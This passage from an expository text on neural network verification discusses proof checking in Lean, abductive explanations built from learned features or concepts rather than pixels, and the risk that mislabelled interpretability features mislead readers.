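People would still have to check what a theorem means. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives an example from outside neural networks. It verifies a program that works out the rules of a simple machine by asking questions about it. Humans wrote the core of the proof, and an AI coding agent added several theorems, including one that the program's answer is correct. Lean checked all the proofs, so the human reviewers had only to check that the theorems expressed the intended properties. That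 check is manageable for a statement like "the network outputs the largest number", but nobody has an agreed formal statement of "the model does not deceive its users".

### Explanations in terms of learned features

Formal researchers can also build explanations from the learned features that mechanistic researchers study. Boumazouza and colleagues note that even for networks trained to be robust, the provably safe region around a detailed photograph may span only a few pixels. An abductive explanation made of pixels would then have to include nearly the whole image, while one made of learned features could be much shorter.

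It would also depend on the mechanism. The AND-first and OR-first networks for x1 OR (x2 AND x3) have the same abductive explanations in terms of their inputs, but their explanations differ if we apply the same definition one layer further in and hold fixed the values that reach the output unit. At (1, 1, 1), the AND-first network then has the explanations {x1} and {h}, because either value is enough to determine the output. The OR-first network has only {p, q}, because its output needs both.

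Two groups have tried this on image classifiers. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) deals with networks that classify an image by comparing it with typical examples learned in training. An explanation is a set of learned features such that every input matching the image on those features gets the same class as the image. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats the activations at one layer as a list of concepts, each present or absent. It then defines abductive and contrastive explanations as before, but over these concepts instead of pixels.

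Using concepts shortens the lists, but the search is still hard. To confirm that a set of concepts is sufficient, one has to consider every combination of the others. The concepts also need checking, as Korznikov and colleagues' partly random sparse autoencoders showed. If the direction a researcher labels "stripes" also responds to fences, a correct proof about that direction can still mislead readers who take it to be about stripes.
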